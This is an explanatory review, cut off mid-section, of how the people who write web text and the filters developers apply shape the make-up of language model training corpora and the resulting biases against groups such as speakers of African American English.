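# Bias and representativeness in language model training text: from the people who wrote it to the model's internal representations

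## Speakers, training text and the meanings of bias

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave language models pairs of short self-introductions with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. Every model was less likely to call the African American English version professional, or its writer educated.

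A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of existing text, called its training corpus. The people who wrote that text are an uneven sample of humanity, and developers change the sample further by discarding much of what they collect. Researchers who study bias and representativeness in training text ask whose writing a corpus contains and how its make-up affects what a model does with different groups of people. Törnberg attributes the difference between the two dialects to the training data, but measured only the models' outputs. Connecting the training data to those outputs takes several steps and requires some vocabulary.

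### How a model learns from text

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have a token of their own, while rarer spellings break into several. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of "building", which may be a single token, and "buildin'", which may become three.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list for every token using the tokens before it, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". These lists are the model's activations, or internal representations. The model uses the last layer's list to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

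Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. It is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 3 for one in twenty. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what each layer computes) in the direction that lowers the average loss.

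Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this over the whole corpus. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, human or AI preferences between answers, and rewards. Often only a few people are behind this later material. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues report in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) that Peking University hired 28 annotators to build PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset.

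### Representative of whom

The speaker population of a corpus is the set of people whose writing or speech it contains. The term comes from data statements, a format for documenting datasets. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, treat a corpus as a sample from a variety of language, which is a population of texts defined by their authors' social background (dialect), their social setting (register), their time span (period), or some combination of these. On this view, every corpus represents some variety, though it may do so badly. A few transcripts and emails from Great Britain, for example, represent British English poorly. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) makes the same point about a "British English" resource containing only London samples. Problems arise when developers intend to represent one variety but collect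 another, or never decide which one they intend.

Representativeness is how closely the speakers and content of a corpus match a stated target population, and the term has no meaning without one. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) likewise defines representativeness bias as divergence from "a known or assumed reference population". For a language model, the target could be internet users, the adults of one country, everyone who speaks a language, or the people who use the model.

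No corpus can represent all of these populations at once. One that represented US adults would give people who never go online the same weight as anyone else, while one that represented internet users would leave them out. The corpus of US adults would also contain very little Indian or Nigerian English, and a corpus for all English speakers would need a great deal of both.

Matching the training text to a model's users may seem practical because they are the people affected by its errors, but who uses a model depends partly on how well it works for them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analysed systems that retrain on data from their users, assuming that users who get poor results tend to leave. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar, high accuracy. Random fluctuations then made one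 group slightly smaller, retraining favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the data held almost nothing from the group that had shrunk. Matching the corpus to current users at that point would preserve the imbalance.

Once the target population is chosen, there is still a choice about how the text should represent it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, contrast a miniature, where each group has the same share as in the population, with coverage, where every relevant group is present whatever its share. If one person in a thousand speaks a certain dialect, a miniature gives that dialect roughly a thousandth of the text, which may be too little for a model to learn from. Including more of the dialect improves coverage but makes the corpus a less accurate miniature.

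A sample also cannot mirror a population in every respect. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the hope that it could to the survey statisticians of the 1890s. They explain that this hope fails because nobody can check every variable, and the match would have to hold for combinations of variables too. Ten attributes with five values each make nearly ten million combinations. So a claim that a corpus is representative depends on the choice of attributes as well as the population.

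### Token shares and the training loss

Suppose that every author belongs to one group, and that training draws sequences of equal length from the corpus. The probability of drawing a particular sequence x is then

p(x) = Σ_g w_g p_g(x)

Here p_g(x) is the probability of drawing x from the text of group g, and w_g is that group's share of the tokens. The shares add up to 1. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for domains such as code, academic writing and web text. Hashimoto and colleagues earlier used the same form for groups of people.

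The weight w_g is a share of tokens, and it can be far from the group's share of people. If a group has n_g members, and on average t_g tokens from each member end up in the corpus, then

w_g = n_g t_g / Σ_h n_h t_h

where the sum in the denominator runs over all groups. Two groups of the same size get different weights if one writes more, or if filters keep more of what it writes. The difference can be large, because an active minority of users produces most of the web's content, as Ziems and colleagues point out.

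The same weights carry over into training. Since the loss is an average over tokens, it splits into the groups' separate averages:

L(θ) = Σ_g w_g L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss on group g's text. Take two groups with equally many members, A with 90% of the tokens and B with 10%. Some change to the parameters lowers the loss on A's text by 0.02 and raises it on B's by 0.10. The overall loss changes by 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 0.10 = −0.008. That is an improvement, so training moves the model that way. If the average ran over people, the result would be 0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.5 × 0.10 = +0.04, and training would move the model the other way. Hashimoto and colleagues use the name representation disparity for the outcome, a low average loss that hides a high loss for a small group.

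A model can still make good predictions for a group with a small weight, because text contains clues about its author and the model can learn to use them. By Bayes' rule, the best possible prediction after a context c is an average of what each group would write next, with group g counting in proportion to w_g p_g(c). Grieve and colleagues mention the British "boot", which Americans call the trunk of a car. After a paragraph about lorries and petrol, a model trained on enough British text should get the word right even if British writers supplied a small part of the corpus. After "put it in the boot" with no other context, the overall weights matter much more. In principle, a small share does most harm where the context contains few clues about the author, or where the corpus holds too little of a group's text for the model to learn its habits.

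Text from other groups can help a model learn what the groups' language has in common, but it can also do harm. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained models on a mixture of Yelp reviews and news and tested them only on reviews. They found that with standard training, text from outside the target group can make a model worse on the target group. Their models are old, and they grouped text by topic rather than by speaker.

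Developers choose weights by source rather than by speaker. In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, Trott imagines a corpus of 60% Wikipedia, 20% news and 20% social media. Readers can infer a good deal about register from those figures, but very little about who the speakers are. Even a declared share of tokens can mislead, because some training runs exclude part of the text from the loss. In one mixture in *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), mathematics made up half of the sampled tokens but only 43.58% of those included in the loss. In the loss formula, w_g is strictly a share of the included tokens.

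### Text by a group and text about it

So far w_g has measured the text that members of a group wrote. The amount of text that other people wrote about them is a separate quantity, and a group can be a frequent subject of a corpus while writing hardly any of it.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that models tend to conflate text by members of a group with text about them. Scraped text rarely comes with its author's identity, and when a text does mention an identity, the writer may well be an outsider. A prompt to answer "as a person with impaired vision" therefore resembles text about such people more than text by them. When the researchers gave GPT-4 that prompt and asked about immigration, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

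They also compared four models' answers with answers from people who hold an identity and from outsiders imitating those people. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons about life with impaired vision and in 23 of 24 about life as a white person. The researchers suspect that white Americans seldom mention their own race, so many of the mentions come from other people. The models date from 2023 and the numbers may no longer hold, but the explanation applies to any model that learns mainly from scraped text without author labels.

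Corpus audits need the same distinction. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of the web corpus C4, tested separately whether a blocklist of words removed documents that mention minority identities and whether it removed documents in dialects of English that white Americans seldom write.

### Four problems under one name

Writers on language models use "bias" to mean at least four things. One is under-representation, where a group supplies, or appears in, a smaller share of the text than its share of the target population. Over 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, a post-training dataset, and Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of these annotators identified as male. Women almost certainly supplied much less than half of that text. This is a property of the corpus, so researchers can check it without training a model.

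Distorted portrayal concerns how text or a model's output describes a group, as in the answer about the border. Wang and colleagues add that models flatten groups, giving a narrower range of answers than real members do, and they attribute this to a loss that rewards the likelier answer. That part of their argument is weaker, because a model that minimised the loss perfectly would reproduce the whole spread of answers in its corpus. The flattening probably comes more from post-training, which Ziems and colleagues also name as a cause, or from the way a program samples answers from the model.

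Association bias is a learned link between a group and a trait, job or judgement. Törnberg changed only the first name in short self-introductions. When the name was distinctive of Black Americans, 18 of 19 models were less likely to call the person self-disciplined. The difference averaged six percentage points across the models, but was statistically significant in only seven models.

A performance gap is a difference in how well a model works for different groups of speakers. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in different voices. In one case, the clinical version has "no hallucinations", while the patient in another version says "I do not see phantoms or spirits". Eight of 11 models chose the right type of dementia when given the clinical wording, but when given the patient's wording, eight chose a different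 type that typically involves visual hallucinations. Average accuracy across all cases fell from 63.5% in the clinical voice to 54.6% and 53.1% in the two patient voices. The patients' versions were also longer and usually added details, so wording may not account for the whole drop.

These problems can share a cause, and Grieve and colleagues hope that sampling dialects properly would help with both. They argue that models trained on such a corpus would serve more speakers well and stereotype less, because groups that are portrayed badly have often had no chance to portray themselves. The argument is more convincing for performance gaps than for stereotypes, since a model needs examples of the language it has to handle. They concede that a balanced corpus of English would still contain racist text, because some English text is racist.

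Other remedies are narrower still. Singh and colleagues had each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical note before answering, which cut the accuracy gap from 9.8 to 4.7 points but left the model and its corpus unchanged, along with any associations in them. Correcting an association in one kind of test also may not correct it in another. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Redirected, Not Removed* that models counter stereotypes when a task is explicit about them and reproduce them when it is implicit. Törnberg's data on hiring show the same split. All 19 models rated applicants with Black or Arab names as more hireable than those with white names, which Törnberg reads as a probable overcorrection in post-training, yet all 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable. An auditor who tested only names would have missed this and concluded that the models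 favour minority applicants.

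## Who writes the text that models learn from

A person's writing reaches a training corpus only if that person goes online and publishes on a page anyone can open, and a crawler (a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches) copies it. These steps exclude a far larger share of some groups than of others. Developers add collections such as Wikipedia, books and code to the crawled text.

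### Who is online and who publishes

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet, 76% of the world's population. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. It is also higher in cities than in rural areas (82% against 63%), and higher among people aged 15 to 24 than among everyone else (86% against 74%). Men and women differ less (79% against 74%). If the world had equal numbers of each, women would make up about 48% of internet users. Lack of access therefore explains very little of the shortage of women among the people who write some sources, but it keeps most people in the poorest countries from writing anything a crawler could find.

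Estimates of which languages people publish in vary widely. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, English accounted for 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish with 6.0% and German with 5.9%. OBDILCI's *WWW state of multilingualism* puts English at about 20% of web pages and Chinese at 19%. W3Techs counts sites, while OBDILCI counts pages and relies partly on modelling rather than measurement. The choice of sites also matters, since OBDILCI's figure for Chinese drops below 3% among the most visited sites.

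For language models, the more useful figure is English's share of Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has saved copies of public web pages since 2008. Developers filter it to make their own corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that filtered versions made up over 80% of the training corpora of GPT-3 and Meta's first Llama, both now old models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated that 35.9% of pages in the August 2026 crawl were only in English, 25.0% combined English with another language and 37.3% had no English.

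About 1.7 billion people, a fifth of the world's population, speak languages that each make up less than 0.1% of the same crawl, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*. That total is rough because the list includes speaker numbers for only seven of its 122 languages. Even if each of the 122 made up just under 0.1% of the crawl, together they would account for only about 12% of it.

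### Which pages a crawler copies

Link-based rankings favour organisations. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the other domains linking to them. The top 1% of domains, which include universities, national news outlets, governments and large platforms, supplied about 29% of the pages with enough text to study. The other 99% included the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Louisville dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant. The archive lacks most pages behind a paywall or login, so it contains little of what people write to friends or for subscribers.

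Skrenta (2026) writes on behalf of Common Crawl in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should be "representative of the open web". The target population is web pages rather than people.

Site owners can also turn crawlers away, mainly with robots.txt, a file listing which crawlers may read which parts of a site. Compliance is voluntary, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed. They collected these files from the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% of the sites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

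The pattern was much more lopsided among news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 3,668 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating site, had classified by political slant and accuracy. They found that 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. These labels are one organisation's judgements, but a second measure gave a similar result. The researchers also grouped sites by audience, using earlier data on what registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of those shared mostly by one party's supporters. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the two groups had blocked Common Crawl at nearly equal rates.

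It is harder to establish whether blocking has already changed training text. In FineWeb, a large filtered English corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from the one-sided sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the rise, and elsewhere in their paper they report increases of around 50% for a similar comparison, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Old crawls also still contain pages saved before the owners objected. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those same pages.

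Some publishers block most AI crawlers but allow one whose owner has paid for a licence. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawler but explicitly block others. Two developers who crawl the web on the same day can therefore collect text by different groups of people.

### Institutions as speakers

The age and gender of a state news agency's reporters explain little about the content of its articles. For text like this, treating the institution as the author is more informative than focusing on individual reporters.

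In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) matched the web addresses of state media outlets against FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing duplicates across crawls. Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, which they class as independent, and outlets where a government controls the editorial line, such as Russia's RT.

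In English, state media made up only 0.36% of FineWeb's pages in 2013, about 0.6% at their peak in 2017 and 0.19% in 2025. Among these pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Part of the rise comes from labelling, because Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and by 2025 the label "controlled" covered the US agency that runs Voice of America. With 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. The last jump, from late 2024, came mostly from independent outlets blocking crawlers. Their page counts fell several-fold while those of controlled outlets changed far less, which fits what Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found among news sites in general.

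State media makes up a much larger share of web text in languages with little other text online. It supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, but only 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. In Māori (6.8%) and Scottish Gaelic (6.4%), all the state media pages come from independent broadcasters, so a high share need not mean propaganda. Without these broadcasters, models would have less text to learn those languages from. In Uyghur, 58.5% of the state media pages come from controlled outlets.

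A government can also publish a lot of text in a language that few of its citizens speak. For a case study of the war in Ukraine, Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the factual statements. One text from a Russian outlet says the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one says Russia annexed it. The two sides published much closer amounts of text in Russian and Ukrainian. Someone who knows only that a corpus is "English news" would not know about these differences in volume and framing. They probably matter for models too. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Waight and colleagues (2026) in which further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

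### Wikipedia, forums and other added sources

Wikipedia's editors are easier to study than most web authors because the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, surveys them. In the 2024 figures reported in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025), 14% of editors worldwide identified as women and 5% as gender diverse. In the United States, 16–18% were women. The Signpost (2024), the editors' own newspaper, looked at a survey with a more even gender balance, but it sampled a different population. In older figures from the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors* (2018), 85% of contributors had some education beyond secondary school.

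These figures are all shares of people who chose to answer, and they don't measure how much text each group wrote. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, report that approved bots made nearly 40% of edits in 2024, much of it routine work such as fixing links. In a few languages, bots also wrote the articles. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has more articles than any language except English because the linguist Sverker Johansson built a program that generates them. Few people edit the Cebuano edition, so a developer who relied on article counts would greatly overestimate how much Cebuano speakers write.

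Women are under-represented, relative to the public, among the people Wikipedia's biographies are about. They were the subjects of 20.38% of English Wikipedia's 2.1 million biographies in June 2026, up from 15.53% in 2014, according to Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red, a group of editors who write missing biographies of women. Among biology professors at leading US research universities, however, women are now more likely than men to have a biography. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have* (2026) gives the shares as 9.36% of 2,104 women and 7.47% of 3,721 men. Bayer and Czarking0 (2026), in *Women in blue?*, date this reversal to 2022. Male professors in this group still have more biographies, roughly 278 compared with 197 for women, because the faculties employ more men.

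English Wikipedia would make up well under 0.1% of a corpus that combined it with the English FineWeb dataset, unless the developer repeated the Wikipedia text. English Wikipedia has just over 5 billion words, while FineWeb has more than 15 trillion tokens.

Less is known about the other additions. In a 2016 Pew survey, 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Those shares may well have changed since, and they include users who only read. Books usually need a publisher and code has to be written by someone who can program, so both probably increase the share of highly educated writers.

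### Inferring who the author was

Most people who write web pages were never surveyed, so researchers have to guess their backgrounds from indirect clues. They usually infer country from the end of the web address, but 55% of addresses in one 2025 crawl had generic endings such as .com, according to Common Crawl. Automatic classifiers can identify a page's language, but not whether an English page came from Lagos or Leeds. Researchers often infer political slant from a site's audience, as in the Twitter data above, which describes the people who shared a page rather than the person who wrote it. Guesses about gender and ethnicity are even less reliable, because they typically rely on names, which many pages lack and which people of different backgrounds share.

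Errors of this kind do the most damage to small groups. Suppose a classifier looks for a group that wrote a fraction p of the pages. It catches a fraction s of that group's pages (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else's. The fraction it flags overall is

q = s p + f (1 − p)

If a group wrote 1% of pages (p), and a classifier flags 90% of that group's pages (s) and 2% of everyone else's (f), it flags 2.9% of all pages (q). That is nearly three times the true share, and more than two thirds of the flagged pages come from other people. A researcher who knows s and f can solve for the true share, p = (q − f) / (s − f). But the correction is only as accurate as s and f, which can change from one kind of page to another.

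### Pages that no person wrote

AI now writes some of the text on the web. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in all. It ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that looks for patterns typical of AI prose. In July 2026, the detector flagged 10% of pages. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 35%, but only 10–15% of pages carry any date, and Pew notes that these are not a random subset.

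Visokay and colleagues arrived at much higher numbers. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages, ran Open Pangram on all of them and a second detector on those with English, and corrected for both kinds of error. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages contained text that AI had generated or edited.

Visokay and colleagues point out that Pew reports only the flagged share, without correcting for AI text the detector missed. This explains only part of the gap between 10% and 33%. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, and in Visokay and colleagues' benchmarks it caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text. Correcting for those rates raises Pew's 10% only to about 13%. To reach 33%, the detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages. The two teams also set different thresholds, and Visokay and colleagues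 dropped pages with under 500 characters of text. Pew's 10% is probably too low for English, but it is unclear by how much.

The studies agree that AI text is increasing and that it is far more common on .com sites than on .edu or .gov ones. Visokay and colleagues also found that it is more common on poorly linked domains (27.5% of pages in the lowest tier, 11.6% in the highest) and in English than in other languages (17.0% for pages with no English). The language comparison is the weakest because Open Pangram detected only 36% of the non-English AI text in their benchmark, so the estimate depends heavily on the correction.

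A speaker population consists of people, and a page by a chatbot fits the definition badly. Somebody asked for the text and put it online, but the wording reflects everyone whose writing trained the chatbot, along with the choices its developer made in post-training. In terms of the earlier mixture formula, if a fraction a of the tokens comes from older models, then

p(x) = (1 − a) Σ_g w_g p_g(x) + a m(x)

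where w_g is now group g's share of the human-written tokens and m(x) is the probability of drawing x from the older models' output. If those models wrote exactly like their own training corpora, m(x) would be another mixture of the same human groups, and an old imbalance would simply count twice. They do not write like that. Pew's researchers found that em dashes have become about twice as frequent on the web since 2023. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of human text and chatbots almost never write it unprompted. With a at 24%, its share of the whole drops to 0.76%, although its speakers write as much as before.

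AI text also distorts the language shares, because some of the English in the crawl was not written by English speakers. If Visokay and colleagues' estimates are right, removing every page with AI text would lower the share of English-only pages in the August 2026 crawl from 36% to about 32% and raise the share of pages without English from 37% to about 41%.

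## How filtering changes whose text is kept

Developers discard most of the web text they collect. C4 kept 156 billion of 1.4 trillion English tokens from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, about 11%, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports experiments with similarly strict filters, including models trained on only 10% or 20% of the available FineWeb-2 text.

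If a filter removed the same fraction of everyone's text, each group's share of the corpus would stay the same. Let w_g be group g's share of the tokens before filtering and r_g the fraction of its tokens that the filter keeps. Its share afterwards is

w'_g = w_g r_g / Σ_h w_h r_h

Suppose a group writes 5% of the text, and a filter keeps 20% of that text and 40% of everyone else's. The group's remaining text is then 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 of the original corpus, and everyone else's is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The group's new share is 0.01 / 0.39, or about 2.6%. Only the ratio between the two rates matters, so keeping 2% and 4% would give the same share. A second filter with the same rates would cut the share again, to about 1.3%.

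### The filters in a typical pipeline

Language identification is usually the first filter. A small classifier estimates the probability that a document is in the target language, and the developer removes documents that score below a cutoff. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cutoffs of 0.5 for Meta's first Llama and 0.99 for C4, though the two used different classifiers. An English page can fall below the cutoff if part of it is in another language, or if it contains many names of products and places from outside the English-speaking world.

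A block list removes every document that contains a listed word. C4's list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Groups lose text if they use a listed word in an ordinary way, or if they often discuss subjects such as sexual health.

Toxicity classifiers estimate how likely a passage is to be abusive, based on examples that people have labelled. If the labellers found a dialect rude, harmless text in that dialect will get a high score. These classifiers also make mistakes unrelated to dialect. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier for Dolma, an open corpus, flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin off a wart.

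Quality classifiers compare web pages with a reference set that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia or books. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method. The developer trains a classifier to tell reference documents from ordinary web pages, scores every page, and keeps a top fraction. An ideal classifier would give document x the score

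s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of drawing x from the reference set and from the web. If a dialect is rarer in the reference set than on the web, its features lower a page's score, however good the writing is. Some developers instead measure how well a small model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page. Others ask a language model to rate pages, as Hugging Face did for FineWeb-Edu, where the ratings measured educational value.

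Deduplication keeps one copy of a text that appears many times, and many developers do it before quality filtering. A group loses more text if its writing circulates in copies, as song lyrics and news agency reports do. When Li and colleagues removed duplicates, for example, their count of state media articles fell by roughly half. The audits below cover the other four kinds of filter but not deduplication.

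### C4's block list

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compared C4 with a version made without the block list. The list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the removed documents were about three times as long as the others. Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

The researchers labelled each document's dialect with a classifier built from tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English. African American English was already very rare before filtering, and by the retention formula its share fell by more than a third, from about 0.11% of documents to 0.07%.

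The list also removed text about minorities. Of the identity terms tested, those for sexual orientations were the most strongly associated with removal. Most of the removed documents that the researchers read were sexual or offensive, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither. Only about 31% of all removed documents belonged to largely sexual topics, and the rest included medical, legal and political text. The researchers recommended against block lists, though they did not compare models trained with and without this one.

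### What quality classifiers favour

OpenAI never released the quality filter it used for GPT-3, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. Their reference set combined Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They used the rebuilt filter to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, which they could match to local census data.

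School newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average. The individual effects were modest. With other factors held constant, a newspaper from a school in a fully urban county would score about seven percentage points higher than one from a school in a fully rural county. Together, the demographic factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

An article's subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, so some of the demographic gap may come from what students in different places write about. The scores also had little relation to other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than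 nonfiction.

Lucy and colleagues tested a wider range of filters on text from a wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with "about" pages and extracted what the owners wrote there about their work and location. They then ran another page from each site through ten quality and language filters. For most filters, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a filter that treated all groups alike would remove about 10% of each group's pages.

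The researchers' version of the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% from realtors' sites. It removed a much smaller share from the sites of game developers, foreign correspondents and other news reporters. A classifier with only Wikipedia as its reference removed about 20% of pages from the sites of people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". The researchers conclude that some quality classifiers filter largely by topic. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored lower, but the relationship was weak.

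Pages associated with Asia scored lowest on all four language classifiers, even after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. One widely used classifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Many of the Asian pages contained paragraphs in another language, and the classifiers sometimes misclassified English text. A country's GDP had no significant relationship with its pages' scores.

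The filters generally removed a smaller share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations' polished text to do better. For example, a set of simple rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, covering features such as length and repetition, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Filtering may therefore slightly offset crawlers' tendency to collect pages from well-linked institutions. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately and did not study race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages. Like Gururangan and colleagues, they measured effects on text and not on a trained model.

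### African American English in open corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora for African American English, using the same dialect classifier as the C4 audit. The table shows some of their results. The figures for RedPajama-v2, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline are estimates from samples.

| Corpus | Documents labelled African American English |
|---|---|
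| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

More than a tenth of Americans are Black. Not all of them speak African American English, and those who do may not write it online, but the shares of documents labeled as African American English are still tiny. RedPajama-v2, which has the highest share, is also one of the least filtered corpora. The effect of filtering is clearest in FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. Its share is about 30 times smaller than FineWeb's, so the filter kept these documents at roughly a thirtieth of the average rate.

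The classifier's label is unreliable. Three native speakers of African American English, all with training in linguistics or computational linguistics, read 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those with a probability above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true shares could be lower than the table suggests, although the classifier may have missed some examples.

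Much of the text that did contain the dialect probably came from outsiders or machines. The annotators judged that a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of it, and most of that looked machine-generated to them. The rest of that 51% included forum posts and companies' social media accounts that exaggerated the dialect, such as one that told customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". At least 12% of the C4 documents labelled African American English shared a sequence of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are real examples of the dialect but a poor guide to how its speakers would talk to a chatbot.

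The annotators considered 24.5% of the texts in C4 stereotypical and 28.9% inappropriate for a language model to produce. These figures are weak evidence because the annotators agreed about stereotypes no more often than expected by chance, and only slightly more often about appropriateness. Both rates were higher before block-list filtering, so the list removed some of the text it was meant to catch. It also made sentences that omit "is" or "are", such as "he running", much rarer. This omission had been the most common feature of the dialect before filtering. Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may therefore affect some regions and social classes more than others.

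They then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower average scores to documents labelled African American English than to those labelled the mainstream variety. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference for good text, which is surprising because Ziems and colleagues expect Wikipedia-based filters to preserve mainly Standard American English.

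The count of 13 is less conclusive than it looks. Deas and colleagues selected documents that a classifier gave at least a 0.8 probability of being African American English, but their annotators had found the dialect in less than a third of C4 texts in that range. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect keyword lists, which any good filter should remove. The documents labelled African American English were also about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan and colleagues found that quality scores rise with length. The 42% removal rate in the C4 audit relies on the same classifier, so it has the same problem with mislabelled documents.

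A second experiment used text of known origin, but it compared types of African American English only with each other. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than lyrics or tweets. Few such transcripts exist online, so even a filter with no bias against the dialect would have little everyday speech to keep. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, and the dialect's low share in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered, supports this view.

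### Filters and mentions of women and minorities

The next two audits examine text about groups, regardless of who wrote it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and tested seven filters on Common Crawl text that mentioned identifiable people, whose gender and origin they looked up in Wikidata, a public database. Many recent reports, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not describe any filtering of harmful text, so the filters in such audits may differ from those that leading developers use now.

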